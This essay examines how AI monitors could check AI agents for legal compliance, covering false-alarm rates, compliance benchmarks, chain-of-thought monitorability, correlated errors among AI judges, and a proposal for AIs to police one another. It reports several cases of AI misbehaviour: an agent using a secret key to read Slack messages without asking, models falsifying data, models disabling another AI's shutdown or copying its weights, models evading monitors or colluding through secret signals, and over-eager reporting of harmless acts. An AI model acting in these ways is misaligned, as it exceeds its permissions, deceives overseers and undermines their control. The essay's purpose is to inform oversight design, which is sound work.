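| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 or 10 | 100 | 9% |

A company can therefore get better results from a mediocre monitor by choosing what it checks. If one in ten of the agents that customers complain about is breaking a rule, the monitor with the 1% false-alarm rate works well on those agents but badly on the rest. Identifiers help because they let the company find an agent's other actions after a customer complains about it. If a second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, passing every alarm to it would leave about 900 true alarms and 100 false ones.

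A very low false-alarm rate is hard to prove because it takes many test cases. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 30,000 lawful cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.01%. Tests of AI as a compliance assessor have used far fewer cases.

### Tests of AI as a compliance assessor

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far of whether language models can judge AI systems' compliance with the AI Act. It tested ten models. Companies rarely publish their technical documentation, so GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 fictional excerpts. It first invented systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. It then planned how each system would comply with or breach one of five articles of the Act, and wrote the documentation to match. The articles cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight,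 and accuracy and security.

Six people with legal training (law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers) supplied the correct answers, because few specialists in the AI Act had time for the work. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The models received the same excerpts and nearly the same instructions, and Marino and colleagues compared their scores with the median of the three human scores.

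Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human median, scoring within one point of it on all but seven excerpts. Its agreement with the median was 0.863 on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count much more than small ones. The weakest model, OpenAI's o3 mini, reached 0.624 and was far too lenient. It scored 54% of the excerpts above the human median and under 2% below it, so a regulator who relied on it would have let many doubtful systems through. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but also less accurate overall.

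The lawyers' agreement with one another was only 0.651, on a different measure that also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. This does not show that Gemini understood the law better than they did, because Gemini was compared with the lawyers' median, which smooths out individual quirks, while the 0.651 measures agreement among individual lawyers. Two of the six lawyers had strong and opposite leanings, and agreement among the other four was 0.786.

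In the worst case, on risk management for a credit-scoring system, one lawyer gave a score of 1 and the other two gave 5. The correct answer was therefore 5, and a model that also gave 1 would have been off by four points. Marino and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the Act being new, as no court had interpreted it when they ran the test.

AIReg-Bench is good evidence that a capable model can read a short document and reach roughly the same conclusion as a panel of lawyers. It doesn't measure a working monitor's miss rate or false-alarm rate. Calculating those would first require deciding which score counts as a breach. Apparent breaches were also far more common in the benchmark than they would be among most agents' actions, since 39% of the lawyers' scores were 1 or 2. Even if all 120 systems had been lawful and a model had passed every one, its false-alarm rate could still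 have been as high as 2.5%.

Real assessments are also longer and often involve a conversation between lawyers, engineers and regulators, whereas each model in the test read one excerpt and gave one answer.

### Whose answers count as correct

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of newer models, which answered questions about the AI Act but did not assess systems. Their company, regenold, organised the test as a public challenge, with 110 questions for five assistants built for regulatory work and three general-purpose ones. Experts wrote a checklist of up to five points for each question, and an answer was fully correct only if it satisfied every point.

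Only two of the five specialist assistants beat all the general-purpose ones overall. The overall score counted speed and brevity as well as correctness, and the specialists' lead mostly disappears on correctness alone. The best specialist answered about 90% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when it could look up passages of the Act, and 63% for the weakest assistant.

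An enforcement notice also has to cite the right provision. The assistants found the right article more often than the right paragraph within it. One general-purpose assistant cited 83% of the expected articles, but only 54% of the expected references when the paragraph also had to match.

Assistants most often failed the question of whether a system that removes duplicates for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. The checklist required a clear "no", and the answer was marked wrong in 45 of 48 judgments, usually because it said "not necessarily". That answer is defensible, because such a system is high-risk if it profiles people. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this item may partly reflect its author's preference. Some of the measured errors are therefore disagreements with whoever wrote the checklist, similar to those among the lawyers in AIReg-Bench.

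The marking worked well. GPT-5.4 compared each answer with the checklist, and a person who reviewed 50 of its decisions, about half of them chosen because they were failures or close calls, agreed with all 50. In two of those cases, however, GPT-5.4 had reached different verdicts when it marked the same answer three times. If the reviewer had seen the other verdict, agreement would have been 48 out of 50. During development, GPT-5.4 had matched the experts better when it used a checklist than when it used a reference answer. This supports turning a legal rule into explicit criteria before asking an AI to apply it.

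Tao and colleagues report no accuracy rate in their September 2026 study of 12 public compliance checkers. They chose not to define a correct legal answer for every case, because the answer often depends on facts and exceptions that a short scenario leaves out. Two of them rated the tools separately, then settled their differences by discussion without calculating how often they had agreed.

The study still documents specific errors. One questionnaire classed any use of real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the Act's ban applies to police use in public places, so a private company that answered truthfully would have received a false alarm. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before giving a verdict. Most of the tools don't use AI, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate language models are.

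### What developers report about runtime monitors

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on monitors that watch AI agents, nearly all from its own measurements. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had earlier given to AI agents. OpenAI replayed each task up to the last step, let Astra take that step with simulated tools, and had its monitor grade the result from 0 to 4.

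A grade of 3 means a reasonable user would probably not have expected the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one such case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat app, without asking.

The monitor gave 34 of the tasks (0.063%) a grade of 3 or higher. Even if all 34 alarms were wrong, the false-alarm rate at this threshold would be about 0.06%, far below the 1% in the first example but six times the 0.01%. The figure doesn't measure how many serious breaches the monitor missed. Another 13.6% of tasks received a grade of 1 or 2, often for minor faults such as overstated confidence, so a company that also sent those to reviewers would have about 137,000 alarms per million tasks.

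OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 serious flags on the same tasks, and OpenAI presents the fall to 34 as a sign that Astra behaves better. Part of the fall could instead come from missed breaches, because monitors generally had more difficulty with Astra in OpenAI's other tests, even when they could see everything it did and wrote. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

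Researchers can measure a monitor's misses only if they know what really happened. In another set of tests, OpenAI had a second model answer questions about what Astra had done, then compared its answers with a grader's labels. OpenAI reports the results as a single score, the share of breaches caught multiplied by the share of lawful cases passed. The score is useful for comparing models but doesn't account for the base rate. If the false-alarm rate of the monitor at the start of this section fell from 1% to 0.01%, its score would rise only from 0.94 to 0.95, but the share of its alarms that are right would rise from 9% to 90%.

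The labels are also open to dispute. In one test of whether an agent had obtained the user's confirmation before acting, OpenAI reviewed the breaches that the monitor seemed to have missed and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. Some were about which file operation needed confirmation. In others, the user had approved the action in a message that the monitor could not see.

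Independent figures are scarcer. The UK AI Security Institute tested some of the abilities that make Astra harder to monitor, but it could not complete tests of Astra as an agent and made no claim about how well monitors catch it overall. The figures published in 2026 therefore support the claim that one developer's monitor rarely raises a serious alarm, but they do not show its miss rate in real-world use.

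### Why written reasoning helps, and why it helps less with Astra

OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise highly destructive behaviour from the actions alone. For example, deleting a customer's files without permission is clearly destructive, whatever the agent's reasoning. Actions are less informative when a rule depends on what the agent knew or why it acted. If an agent does badly on a safety test, its answers look much the same whether it lacked the ability or deliberately held back. The reasoning it writes before answering may show which happened.

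In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. Reading the reasoning also caused some false alarms. On coding tasks designed to be impossible without cheating, the monitor flagged Sol in some cases where Sol had tried a forbidden shortcut and then undone it. A law that punishes only completed acts would treat those cases as lawful.

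According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" with Astra compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out from the written reasoning what the model did.

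OpenAI attributes most of the decrease to shorter reasoning. Astra often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes writes almost nothing before it acts. In several tests, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared passages of similar length, but it remained in a test that added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra wrote down seemed unrelated to the opinion.

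If a hiring program marks people down for career breaks, its written reasoning may mention only their skills. Reasoning that shows no sign of discrimination is therefore weak evidence that the program complies with anti-discrimination rules, and the regulator would still need to test the program with paired CVs.

The UK AI Security Institute's results help explain why Astra writes less. Without writing any reasoning, Sol could solve, half the time, competition maths problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra could do the same with problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems appeared in its training data. It also found that Astra's reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

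The decrease affects outside monitors too. Customers normally see only summaries of the reasoning, and in the institute's long simulated cyber tasks up to 80% of the summaries were missing. An auditor who relied on them would often have had only the actions to examine.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respects security and safety limits better than Sol and that a model's own good behaviour is the main protection, with monitoring as an extra layer. That argument is reasonable for a company that trains the model and can test it for months, but it is less helpful to a regulator, who needs evidence about particular acts. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when researchers told it to. If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking into alternatives, such as monitoring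 activity inside the network.

### Long records and unfamiliar breaches

A monitor that works on short records may fail on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent records of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short records were barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short records did not predict this. Average performance across all seven declined smoothly, so it described none of them well. A buyer would have to test each monitor on records as long as the ones it will check.

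Some failures had nothing to do with length. *The Oversight Gap* included cases in which the record was equally likely however the agent had behaved. Monitors that saw a single record of this kind scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, no better than chance. A more capable monitor would do no better, because the record doesn't contain the evidence it would need. The monitor needs something else to compare with the record, such as a second record or the bank's own list of payments.

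Monitors can also miss breaches that nobody anticipated. Checks for overspending and misleading claims, for example, would not have covered the household's Qwen agents logging in to a neighbour's router. OpenAI recently raised the number of categories of misbehaviour it tracks from six to eleven, and will presumably add more. Its grade 3 partly deals with this problem by using a broader test, whether a reasonable user would object, which can cover behaviour that nobody has listed. But reasonable users disagree, so a broad test is likely to produce more disputed alarms than a narrow one.

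Tests can also make rare breaches look easier to catch than they are. OpenAI reserves grade 4 for behaviour that forms part of a wider harmful plan, and its monitor has given that grade only by mistake or in artificial tests, so nobody can calculate a miss rate for real cases until some occur. When Marino and colleagues started work on AIReg-Bench, they gave short instructions to the model that wrote the excerpts, and it produced violations that were far too obvious. It took repeated work with lawyers to get plausible ones.

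### Changes to the monitor, the agent and the law

A monitor's accuracy may change after it is measured, because a provider can replace the model inside it without the user noticing. Tao and colleagues gave one chat-based checker the same description of a system twice, with the same prompt. The checker wrongly classed the system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, and correctly classed it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. A company that received the first answer might have cancelled its product before the update.

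The share of a monitor's alarms that are right also depends on how often the agent it watches misbehaves. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave both of OpenAI's models a simulated research task. Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If the monitor with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate had watched them both, about 98% of its alarms about Sol would have been right, but only about 14% of its alarms about Astra, because Astra falsified data so much less often. Apollo warns that Astra's low rate is not strong evidence of good behaviour, since the model often recognised that it was in a test.

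Marino and Lane point out that a system may change during a check, leaving the verdict out of date by the time it arrives. This is why they want their Inspector to be fast.

Virgolin and colleagues based their correct answers on the AI Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the July amendments changed its deadlines and added prohibitions. After those amendments, an assistant that correctly gave the new deadline for high-risk systems would have been marked wrong.

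A monitor's operator can detect much of this by keeping a set of cases with agreed answers and testing the monitor on them after every update. Lawyers would have to review the answers whenever the law changed, and the operator would need to add recent cases, or the set would gradually stop resembling what the agents do.

### What a check costs

Marino and colleagues cite estimates that human assessment of one AI system under the Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500. A language model can read the same documents in minutes, and the saving is considerable even if a lawyer then spends half a day on its findings.

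The cost of runtime monitoring is harder to estimate because it has to cover every action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all external use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. Anthropic reported that an early version of its classifiers increased computing by 24%, which gives some idea of the scale, though those classifiers do a different job. Monitoring can also slow an agent down. Most of the assistants in Virgolin and colleagues' test answered within about 20 seconds, and the fastest took around five. Five seconds is quick for a lawyer with a question, but waiting that long before each of 200 actions would add nearly 17 minutes to an agent's work.

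For many companies, people's time will cost more than computing. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, checking the alarms from the monitor with the 1% false-alarm rate takes 912 hours per million actions, or nearly an hour for each breach found. With the 0.01% monitor, it takes about 87 hours, or five and a half minutes for each breach. At €30 an hour, the better monitor saves almost €25,000 in reviewers' time, so a company could pay almost 2.5 cents more per action for it and still save money.

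## Whether AI monitors stay independent of the AIs they watch

An accurate, affordable monitor is still a poor safeguard if it overlooks the same things as the agent it watches or has a reason to protect that agent. Brin's plan for AIs to police one another relies on rivalry to prevent this.

### Brin's argument and its critics

Brin set out most of the argument in his essay for WIRED. It has four premises:

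1. Powerful people have behaved well only when rivals could hold them to account. Brin's examples are markets, science, democracy, sports and courts, where competitors gain by exposing each other's cheating and mistakes.
2. AIs could do the same to one another, and could keep up with AIs that have become too fast for people to follow.
3. They would first have to be separate individuals. Each would have a registered name and a "soul kernel", a part of the program that stays in one known computer, where anyone can query it to confirm which AI they are dealing with. The rest of the program could run anywhere.
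4. Rewards, such as extra memory or processing power, would lead AIs to report others that misbehave. People wouldn't have to define every kind of misbehaviour in advance.

Brin (2026), in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, calls competition of this kind "the only method that ever tamed human predators". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who talked with Brin on the Mindplex Podcast, objected that this is evidence about evolved animals, and that an engineered mind might find its own errors without rivals. Brin conceded that he couldn't be sure his method would work, but said people should start with the only one that has worked so far. That is a fair reason to try it, but history gives less support to rivalry alone than he suggests, because opposing lawyers argue before a judge and rival teams play under a referee.

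Brin expects AIs to catch each other because "the watchers are made of the same stuff as the watched". This similarity makes the monitors as fast as the AIs they watch, but it could also give them the same blind spots.

Goertzel's main objection to the third premise was that 10,000 AIs, unlike 10,000 people, could merge into one mind, so most of the AIs would have to want to stay separate. Brin replied that a single dominant mind does badly because nobody corrects its delusions, which gives AIs their own reason not to merge. He also expected people to control electricity and chips for another 20 to 30 years, and to refuse to deal with AIs that have no ID. Goertzel answered that there is no unified "us" to refuse them, since countries are at war and already reject each other's documents. Brin agreed, and both thought AIs should hold one another to account in the early years, when each is likely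 to be allied with some group of people.

A reader of Brin's blog asked whether an AI that doesn't run on its own hardware is an individual. The soul kernel gives each AI an address, but two AIs with different names and addresses can run on the same model.

The futurist Michael Anissimov challenged the fourth premise in reply to an earlier text by Brin. He argued that people care about belonging to a society because they evolved in groups, and that AIs may have no such motive. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* answers that AIs won't need one, because the advantages of taking part in civilisation will leave them no other rational choice. This argument is more convincing for an AI that runs a business for years than for an instance that exists for ten minutes.

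Brin's 2026 book, *AIlien Minds*, adds an argument from biology. As he explained to Techstrong TV (2026), early life formed membranes around cells, and evolution could then select among separate organisms. He argues that today's AIs copy themselves and each other without such boundaries, so there is no distinct entity to hold accountable. He wants people to hire "white hat" AIs against "black hat" ones, as they would hire a lawyer to face another lawyer. The book also proposes "disputation arenas", formal contests modelled on courts, scientific peer review and markets, in which AIs would test each other's claims. Since the book came out, Brin has argued that keeping AIs on sealed computers only favours those that escape, so AIs need positive incentives to become individuals.

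Like lawyers, rival AIs need clients with opposing interests to be independent. Two lawyers from the same firm have separate names and licences, but nobody would want them to represent both sides of a case.

*Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (Brin, 2026) gives a small example of one AI checking another. Claude criticised ChatGPT's review of Brin's book and found that the review had left out individuation and disputation arenas entirely. But Claude had already read Brin's notes on the review's faults, which makes its check worth much less. Brin warned readers not to draw firm conclusions from the comparison.

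### When two monitors miss the same breach

Rivalry can't make an AI report a breach that it hasn't noticed. Suppose two monitors each miss a share *q* of breaches. If their misses are independent, both miss *q*² of the breaches. *Correlated failure* means that they tend to miss the same ones, and the share that both miss is then

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the monitors miss exactly the same breaches. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, in which *ρ* is the probability that both monitors miss a breach minus *q*², divided by *q*(1 − *q*). The divisor is the value of that difference when both monitors miss exactly the same breaches.

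If each of two monitors misses 5% of breaches, both miss 0.25% of breaches when their misses are independent and about 2.6% when the correlation between their misses (*ρ*) is 0.5.

The same formula applies to false alarms, where correlation does more damage. When the monitor with the 1% false-alarm rate checked a million shopping actions, an independent second monitor cut its false alarms to about 100. If *ρ* is 0.5 for both kinds of error, about 930 true alarms and 5,000 false ones remain, so about 16% of alarms are correct instead of 90%.

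### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

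The overlap was larger in a test on law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If a company used such a panel as a monitor, the majority would often outvote a model that was right. The company could instead investigate whenever any model flagged a problem, but it would then have more false alarms to review.

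Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured *ρ* directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking models to choose the better of two responses, using pairs with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. But the average correlation of their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. (The formula gives a similar figure, 7.4, for two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time.) On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual models.

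A panel of *n* judges provides roughly as much independent evidence as

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

uncorrelated judges. For these three, that is 1.4. However many judges someone adds, the result never exceeds 1 ÷ *ρ*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation among the models was 0.39, which makes the nine together worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Giving the better models more weight barely helped.

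The models in both experiments compared texts rather than looking for breaches of a law, so the correlations may differ for compliance monitors. Kohli also treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which they disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Legal rules present the same difficulty, as the lawyers who scored documents for Marino and colleagues showed.

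Regulators could also misread such panels by treating every vote as separate evidence. If ten AI judges each examine 100 cases to find out which of two companies' agents behaves better, they produce 1,000 votes, but the ten votes on each case are not independent. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, treating the votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each case counted only once.

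Shared errors can also hurt the innocent. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with fewer than 1% if the employers had picked at random. Some of those applicants presumably didn't suit the job. Even so, if banks buy similar monitors and one bank wrongly refuses an honest agent, the others may refuse it too.

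### Judges that favour models like themselves

A monitor might also be too lenient towards models like itself. In a 2024 experiment by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, GPT-4 correctly distinguished its own summaries of news articles from other writers' summaries 73.5% of the time. They also found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more it preferred that text.

Choosing a monitor from a different company doesn't make it fully independent. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without showing the judges the right answers. The researchers measured how similar two models were by how much their mistakes overlapped on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar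 to it, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

In one case, the judge was Qwen2.5's largest model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It marked a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a large Meta model's answers correct 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Meta model had scored 51%.

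This favouritism can come from shared mistakes, without any loyalty between models. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will mark another model's wrong answer as correct if the judge would give the same answer. It will also mark a better model down for being right where the judge is wrong. If an agent and its monitor both wrongly classify a customer notice as lawful, the monitor will approve it. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so the problem may grow.

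### Whether AIs report or shield other AIs

Monitors might also notice a breach and not report it. In 2026, researchers led by Yujin Potter at the University of California, Berkeley, tested seven models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on simulated tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown. The researchers did not ask the models to protect the other AI and gave them only a record of past dealings with it. Models still introduced deliberate errors, changed the shutdown settings or copied the other AI's weights elsewhere. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown about 15% of the time when the other AI had been uncooperative, and almost always when it had been cooperative.

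These scenarios were artificial, and some models may have been playing a role the story suggested. Saving an AI from shutdown also differs from hiding its breach of a rule. But the effect of past cooperation is a bad sign for any scheme in which the same AIs monitor each other for months.

In other tests, AIs have been too quick to report. When Anthropic tried out Petri, its tool for testing models, some models reported their fictional employers for acts described in the scenario as harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. These models accused people and companies rather than other AIs, but Brin's scheme would reward AIs for each accusation, giving them even more reason to make weak ones.

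### Silence as a form of collusion

Two AIs that can report each other may both do better by staying silent, just as two shops may both earn more if neither undercuts the other. In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but with two sellers they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. They also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

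Language models can do this too. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices, and the agents kept them above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Some evidence also comes from real markets. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose by more than a quarter after both stations appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The economists had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software.

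Reporting differs from pricing, but the incentives are similar. Suppose two companies' agents each gain €1,000 a month by breaking a rule, and each company's AI monitors the other's agent. If one monitor files a report, the other retaliates and both agents lose the income for good. If *d* is the chance each month that the two keep dealing with each other, and *G* is the monthly gain, the expected value of future silence is

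*Gd* ÷ (1 − *d*)

A €5,000 reward for reporting would be too small at *d* = 90%, where silence is worth €9,000, but more than enough at *d* = 50%, where silence is worth €1,000. If the two will never meet again, any reward is enough.

The lasting registered names Brin proposes let an AI build a reputation, but they also let other AIs recognise who reported them and retaliate. An authority could reduce this problem by assigning monitors at random, changing them often and hiding the reporter's name from the accused AI. The reporter would still need a registered identity, but only the authority would see it.

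Competition law would probably not help. The main American law against cartels requires an agreement, and similar behaviour alone doesn't prove one. In 2015, a man who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to fixing prices with pricing software, but he and his competitors had first agreed to do it. If two monitors merely learned to ignore each other's breaches, there would be no such agreement to find, and their silence might have nothing to do with prices. A rule could instead require every operator's monitor to meet a minimum detection rate in tests. Failing would break the rule whatever the cause, so prosecutors would not need to prove what the AIs had intended.

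### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on shared misses | Effect on collusion | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors from different makers | Small among leading models | Useful if the makers are rivals | Less similar models tend to be less accurate |
| Human spot checks | Small when breaches are rare | Useful if AIs can't predict which cases people will read | Reviewers' time |
| Planted test cases | Measures them directly | Useful unless the monitor recognises the tests | Someone must keep writing realistic ones |
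| Rewards for verified reports | None if no AI notices the breach | Useful if the reward exceeds the value of silence | False and provoked reports |

Buying a monitor from another company does little by itself to make its errors independent. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, so a weak second monitor can be useful. If a strong monitor misses 5% of breaches, a weak one misses 30%, and their error correlation (*ρ*) is 0.07, about 2.2% of breaches get past both. That is slightly fewer than would get past two strong monitors with a *ρ* of 0.5. The weak monitor will probably raise more false alarms, so it works best where people have the capacity to investigate them.

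Human spot checks find few missed breaches when people choose cases at random. In the example with a million shopping actions, two strong monitors with *ρ* at 0.5 both miss the same 26 breaches. If people read 10,000 of the actions that neither monitor flagged, at five minutes each, they will spend more than 800 hours and probably find none of the 26. They would find nearly 50 breaches in the same time by reading cases where the monitors disagree, but one monitor has already flagged each of those. Customers' complaints and other outside evidence are better guides to the breaches that both monitors missed.

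Planted test cases are breaches the tester created, so the tester knows the correct answer. Airport security uses the same method when it adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. Suppose a regulator plants 300 breaches among the actions that two monitors check, and each monitor misses about 5% of them. If the monitors are independent, at most one breach should get past both. If *ρ* is 0.5, about eight probably will. A few hundred cases are therefore enough to reveal a serious overlap. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose how to combine the judges' votes. They found that the average correlation can be misleading, because it may fall even as one group of judges develops a shared weakness that makes the majority less reliable.

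Planted cases can also expose collusion. In 2023, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied an arrangement in which one copy of GPT-4 wrote programs and another checked them for deliberate security holes. The two copies could settle on a secret signal without communicating, since each can predict what the other would choose. The checker would then pass any program that contained the signal. If the researchers plant their own flawed programs, the checker can collude undetected only if it can tell them apart from the other copy's. This is harder if a weaker but trusted model rewrites the programs first, because the rewriting may destroy the signal. The method still fails if the planted cases look artificial, and models such as OpenAI's Astra sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

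If AIs are rewarded for reporting breaches, they should also be penalized for rejected reports. If a verified report earns *W* and a rejected one costs *F*, an AI profits on average from reporting whenever the chance of verification exceeds *F* ÷ (*W* + *F*). With a reward of €900 and a penalty of €100, that threshold is 10%. Raising the penalty to €900 raises it to 50%. An AI might also induce another to commit a breach to collect the reward, for instance by hiding an instruction on a web page. The authority should refuse to pay for breaches that the reporter helped to cause, and it needs records of the dealings between the two AIs to identify such cases.

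### Who checks the monitor

An AI that checks another AI may itself need checking, but adding more monitors soon stops helping much if they tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two monitors' errors is 0.5, any number of monitors provides no more independent evidence than two uncorrelated ones. Brin would have AIs watch and accuse one another, but that doesn't help with a mistake they all share.

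A chain of AIs monitoring other AIs can end with evidence that doesn't depend on an AI's judgment. A bank's records show whether a payment went out, whatever any monitor concluded. When testers plant a breach, they already know the correct answer and can check the monitor's report against it. This kind of evidence may be enough to decide whether an AI exceeded a spending limit or left out a required disclosure.

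When a rule requires judgment, people have to make the final check. They also make mistakes, but their mistakes seem to overlap less than the models' do. Kohli calculated that the human annotators were worth an effective 5.8 independent votes on the items where the nine models were worth 2.2. But a reviewer who reads the monitor's conclusion first may adopt it, so reviewers should judge some cases without seeing it.

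Those people need supervision too, and financial auditing shows how this can work. In the United States, accountants audit companies, a public board inspects the accountants, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board, and Congress and the courts can overrule the commission. People at every level can make mistakes, but different people appoint and pay them at each level, and investors who lose money can bring their own evidence.

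The provider could run the AI monitor, while an auditor whom the provider could not dismiss would plant test cases and keep them secret. A regulator would inspect the auditor's work and publish the detection rates. People who believed that the monitor had missed a breach or wrongly accused their agent could take their evidence to the regulator, and then to a court.

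## From a monitor's alert to a legal sanction

A monitor's alert is only an allegation, and the law usually requires an investigation before any penalty. Suppose a dental clinic in the EU uses an AI voice agent to remind patients about check-ups. The agent's provider labels each call and sends the labels to a national authority. The authority's monitor flags a call in which the agent introduced itself as Emma and apparently never disclosed that it was an AI, which would breach the AI Act's transparency duty.

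### Following one alert

The authority first has to preserve the recording, the agent's instructions at the time, and the monitor's version and threshold as evidence, because any of these may change within days. Software can copy all of this as soon as the alert arrives and store a hash that would reveal later changes. From December 2027, the AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. A dental reminder service is not high-risk, so its provider might already have deleted the recording.

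The call's identifier identifies one instance of the agent, and the provider's records connect that instance to the clinic. Software can do this lookup too, but a lawyer may have to decide who is responsible for the call. The provider must build in the disclosure, but the clinic may have rewritten the greeting, so the authority should write to both.

Before it does, a person should listen to the call. She might learn that the clinic's phone system had announced an AI assistant before the recording began, in which case she would close the file. Marino and Lane would automate this step as well, with an Inspector that reports the breach and a Mechanic that changes the agent. They want the changed version to go live without a human tester, because waiting for one loses some of the speed that justifies automation. They accept that an unnecessary repair could make a lawful system unlawful. In the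 clinic's case the Mechanic would probably just add a second disclosure, which does little harm, but an automatic fine for the same mistake would be much worse.

If there was no announcement, the authority must tell the provider what it is accused of and let it reply. Under the EU's general rules on product supervision, which also cover AI systems, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. The authority must also give exact reasons and explain how to appeal. Software could draft and send the notice, but a person should judge the reply, especially if the provider blames the clinic.

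The authority then decides whether it has proved a breach. American civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. When European courts review fines for price-fixing, they give the company the benefit of any doubt, and they would probably do the same for large fines under the AI Act. One bad phone call is weak evidence of a faulty design, so the authority would want to examine more calls or place some itself. The provider could challenge a fine in court.

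In Europe, the GDPR also generally forbids decisions that rely solely on automated processing if they seriously affect a person, though it allows exceptions. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a monitor's score might count as a decision if a bank's staff almost always follow it when deciding whether to block a customer's agent. Companies can't invoke this rule, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

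In the United States, the constitutional right to due process applies when the government takes away someone's benefits or property. Courts weigh what the person could lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce the risk of error, and how much those safeguards would burden the government. The right doesn't apply to a private bank or app store, so a user's contract largely determines whether she gets a hearing.

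### Revoking, pausing and fining

If several services check the same identifier, an authority can do more than fine someone.

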